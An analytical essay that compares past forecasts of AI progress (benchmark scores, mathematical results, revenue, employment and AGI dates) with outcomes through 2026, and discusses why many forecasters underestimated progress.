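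Forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, failed even sooner. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd, who had predicted 23% for the end of 2026, reports a higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025. The error looks somewhat larger than it was because the hard part of the test had only 15 problems, as a reader of the Institute's article pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the four best earlier models had solved three between them.

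LEAP's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon were tested almost as quickly. In a survey that began on April 20, 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours at the time, and the public's median was 3 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, before the survey closed. Todd had predicted about 6 hours, which would take only one more doubling.

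Forecasters also underestimated AI progress before ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. On four questions about AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Rapid improvement in language models explains all four misses, so they are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent errors would be. But the participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and it cost $7.50.

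AI Digest's volunteers were much more accurate about AI. The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025, which Epoch AI compared with the results.

| Test | Best score at the time of the survey | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
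| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is therefore a little too strong. The volunteers were forecasting only a year ahead, which helps, but so were LEAP's experts when they predicted 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro. The volunteers' close interest in AI probably mattered too.

### The missed mathematics forecast

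The largest miss was in mathematics. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of Millennium Prize rank. In November 2026, less than two years after the survey, AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Brune and van Erven (2026), in *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, also list the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the year's results. VentureBeat reports that people still supplied the initial strategies, so the proof might not count under a strict reading of the survey question, but a date 28 years away would still look much too late.

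LEAP's experts were less pessimistic. Their median chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The 10% will probably count as a good forecast because LEAP treats a problem as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that this rule led him to give only a 2% chance for 2027, though he gave 40% for 2030.

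A forecaster can therefore score well on this question while being completely wrong about AI. The 20% forecast for 2030 will probably look much worse, unless the Clay Institute takes seven years, as it did over the Poincaré conjecture, the only earlier success.

Some panelists had better reasons than others for their low numbers. One mathematician wrote that current AI could apply known techniques but didn't seem capable of deep creativity. Others doubted Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind might solve a Millennium problem within a year and a half. Hassabis was nearly right about the date, but OpenAI was the company that announced a solution, to the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also predicted rapid progress in mathematics, a prediction the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy."

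### Why the forecasts were too slow

Todd made one of his mistakes because he doubted that AI would keep improving at the faster pace seen since 2024. In early 2025 it was unclear whether that pace would continue or fall back to the old one. His forecasts were often about halfway between the two trends, but AI stayed on the faster one.

He also misjudged how scores rise. If steady progress doubles a low score at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a gain of two points and expects another two will guess far too low. A score can't double once it passes 50%, but the odds (right answers divided by wrong ones) can.

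Forecasts of FrontierMath scores depend heavily on the scale used to extrapolate. The best score rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025. Adding percentage points at the same rate gives about 70% for September 2026, while multiplying the odds at the same rate gives about 90%, much closer to the actual 94%. However, the odds method gives only 55% if the starting score is the 24% that OpenAI's o3 model reached in December 2024.

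Todd's worst forecast was a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. This was reasonable, and no trend line could have tested it in advance.

Still, forecasters should probably trust trends more than most did. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the rule either. Many of the questions were about rare events or things that change slowly, which favors such a rule.

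### Use, revenue and jobs

Todd also counts AI-assisted work among the things forecasters underestimated. The median LEAP expert expected generative AI to assist with 4% of American work hours in 2025, and the year-end figure was 5.7%. But the survey gave panelists a 2024 figure of 2%, which the economists who produced it later revised to 4.1%. The experts had therefore predicted that use would double, and it grew by only about 40%. If they had expected the same growth from the revised figure, they would have predicted about 8%, which would have been too high.

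The median expert predicted 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. Use was 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. If it keeps growing at its pace since 2024, it will reach 8% or 9% by the end of 2027, so the 2027 forecast may turn out to be right because two errors canceled out.

An outdated starting figure also partly explains why the revenue forecast was too low. AI Digest's volunteers predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the total was about $6.4 billion. The same growth rate from that starting point would have given about $22 billion, still much too low.

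Revenue continued to beat forecasts in 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion may have been too high.

Most forecasters expected no large effect on growth or employment by now, and they have been right. LEAP's experts expected a modest effect later. Their median forecast was for white-collar employment to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% on the previous trend. The volunteers expected the public to react sooner than it did. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did.

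Dwarkesh Patel summed up this mixed record by saying that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thought the 2025 results largely supported him, except on revenue. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found a similar pattern in an earlier Metaculus tournament, where forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated most other measures, including economic ones, though to a lesser extent.

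The limited disruption to the labor market so far is weaker evidence for long timelines than it seems, because many people with short timelines also predicted it. When Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, he also expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while. High test scores are mainly evidence against forecasts of late AGI that assumed scores would rise slowly. People who always considered the tests a poor guide to real work have less reason to change their minds.

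The results also suggest that deployment may not be easier to forecast, because it is hard to extrapolate from figures that are out of date or later revised. Better statistics on how people use AI would probably help forecasters more than another survey of experts.

### AI 2027 and other bold predictions

*AI 2027* has done well for a scenario that many people considered extreme. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded it by pace, so a change that took a year instead of the predicted six months would score 50%. In February 2026, they first estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 80% of the predicted pace from April 2025, the world would reach the scenario's August 2026 stage in December 2026, four months late.

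Individual predictions varied widely around the average. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified reached 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion in about six months, compared with two months in the scenario. But revenue grew faster than predicted. In September 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's leading company.

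The grade also depends on how the graders calculate it. In February, averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have raised the result from about 65% to 75%. Progress on coding time horizons was at 104% of the pace in the group's original model but only 66% of the pace in its published graph, because the graph contained an error. The authors were also grading their own work, and their boldest predictions are about 2027.

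Many other bold predictions have failed outright. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that tracks prominent claims, lists the last four predictions in this table as misses.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, AI pioneer, 1965 | Machines will be able to do any work a person can do | 1985 |
| Marvin Minsky, AI pioneer, 1967 | The problem of creating artificial intelligence will be largely solved | Within a generation |
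| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer, 2016 | AI will outperform radiologists, so hospitals should stop training them | 2021 |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI, 2024 | AI will be smarter than any human | End of 2025 |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, 2025 | AI agents will join the workforce | 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2025 | AI will write 90% of code | 2025 |

Simon's forecast was wrong by more than 40 years. The recent company claims may turn out to be much closer. Todd found that developments AI company leaders expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months. Hinton's and Altman's predictions were also partly about hospitals and firms, which may change long after the technology does.

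By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five predictions, and only one was correct, the prediction that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. That 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general, because the site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing claims.

People are also less likely to remember a failed prediction if it was cautious. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that 20 years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI solved Millennium problems. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he complains that when AI does something skeptics had said it couldn't do, some of them claim that nobody ever doubted it and name a new test.

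### Is AGI always 20 years away?

People have long joked that AI is always 20 years away, and Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found some support for this in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). They examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s, and more than a third expected it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. One explanation is that a date 20 years away is soon enough to interest people, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it.

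The data are limited to 95 predictions over about 60 years, and nearly two thirds of them fell outside the 15-to-25-year range. They were also public statements that someone happened to collect, and researchers who think AI is a century away have little reason to say so publicly.

Surveys are a better test because they collect forecasts from many people at once. If the predicted date always moves later as time passes, the number of years in the last column below should stay about the same.

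| Group and year of survey | 50% chance of human-level AI by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed in 2016 and again in 2019: first answer | 2062 | 46 |
| The same researchers: second answer | 2076 | 57 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The first two rows come from *Forecasting AI Progress*, where the forecast date moved 14 years later in only three years. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the date then moved much closer in the AI Impacts surveys. Sarma and colleagues also find a shift toward earlier dates across surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. On Metaculus, the forecast for AGI went from about 50 years away to about five.

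In 2026, LEAP's experts gave a median of 2050, which was 24 years away and fits the joke that AGI is always a couple of decades off. But superforecasters' expected wait fell from 59 years in 2022 to 21 in 2026, although the definitions differed. If LEAP's median in 2029 is 2053, after three more years of rapid progress, there will be better reason to suspect that its experts choose 24 years because it feels comfortable.

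### What short-range accuracy says about an AGI date

The AI Futures Project calls it naive to trust the AGI dates of whoever has predicted recent progress best. By that reasoning, human-level AI would perhaps arrive in 2030, because AI Digest's volunteers were about right on test scores and their median forecast for it was 2030.

The evidence suggests that accuracy on short-term forecasts is largely unrelated to views about AGI timelines or long-term risk. Volunteers who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions settled so far had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. People can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree about what a high score means for AGI.

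A successful short-range forecast should change an AGI estimate less if people with the opposing view also expected the result. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance, and then test scores rise quickly. If they thought such a rise was twice as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2035 as in one where it doesn't, their estimate should rise to 46%. If they thought it was 80% likely in the first world and 70% likely in the second, their estimate should rise only to 33%.

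LEAP's panelists have changed their forecasts fairly little. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, they predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 means an impact like electricity's and 9 means one like agriculture's. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups answered before the autumn's mathematical results, which many of them had considered unlikely before 2030.

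Forecasters can use this record to correct errors of the same kind. If LEAP's experts keep underestimating test scores, it makes sense to expect higher scores than they predict. But there is no good way to convert that error into a number of years to subtract from 2050, because the experts' AGI date also depends on whether AI can do work the tests don't cover.

A more direct test comes in 2030. The 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave this a 1% chance. If he does, the result will favor a forecaster who had said 50% over the superforecasters by 50 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only about 2 to 1, because they gave that outcome a 99% chance and the other forecaster gave it 50%.
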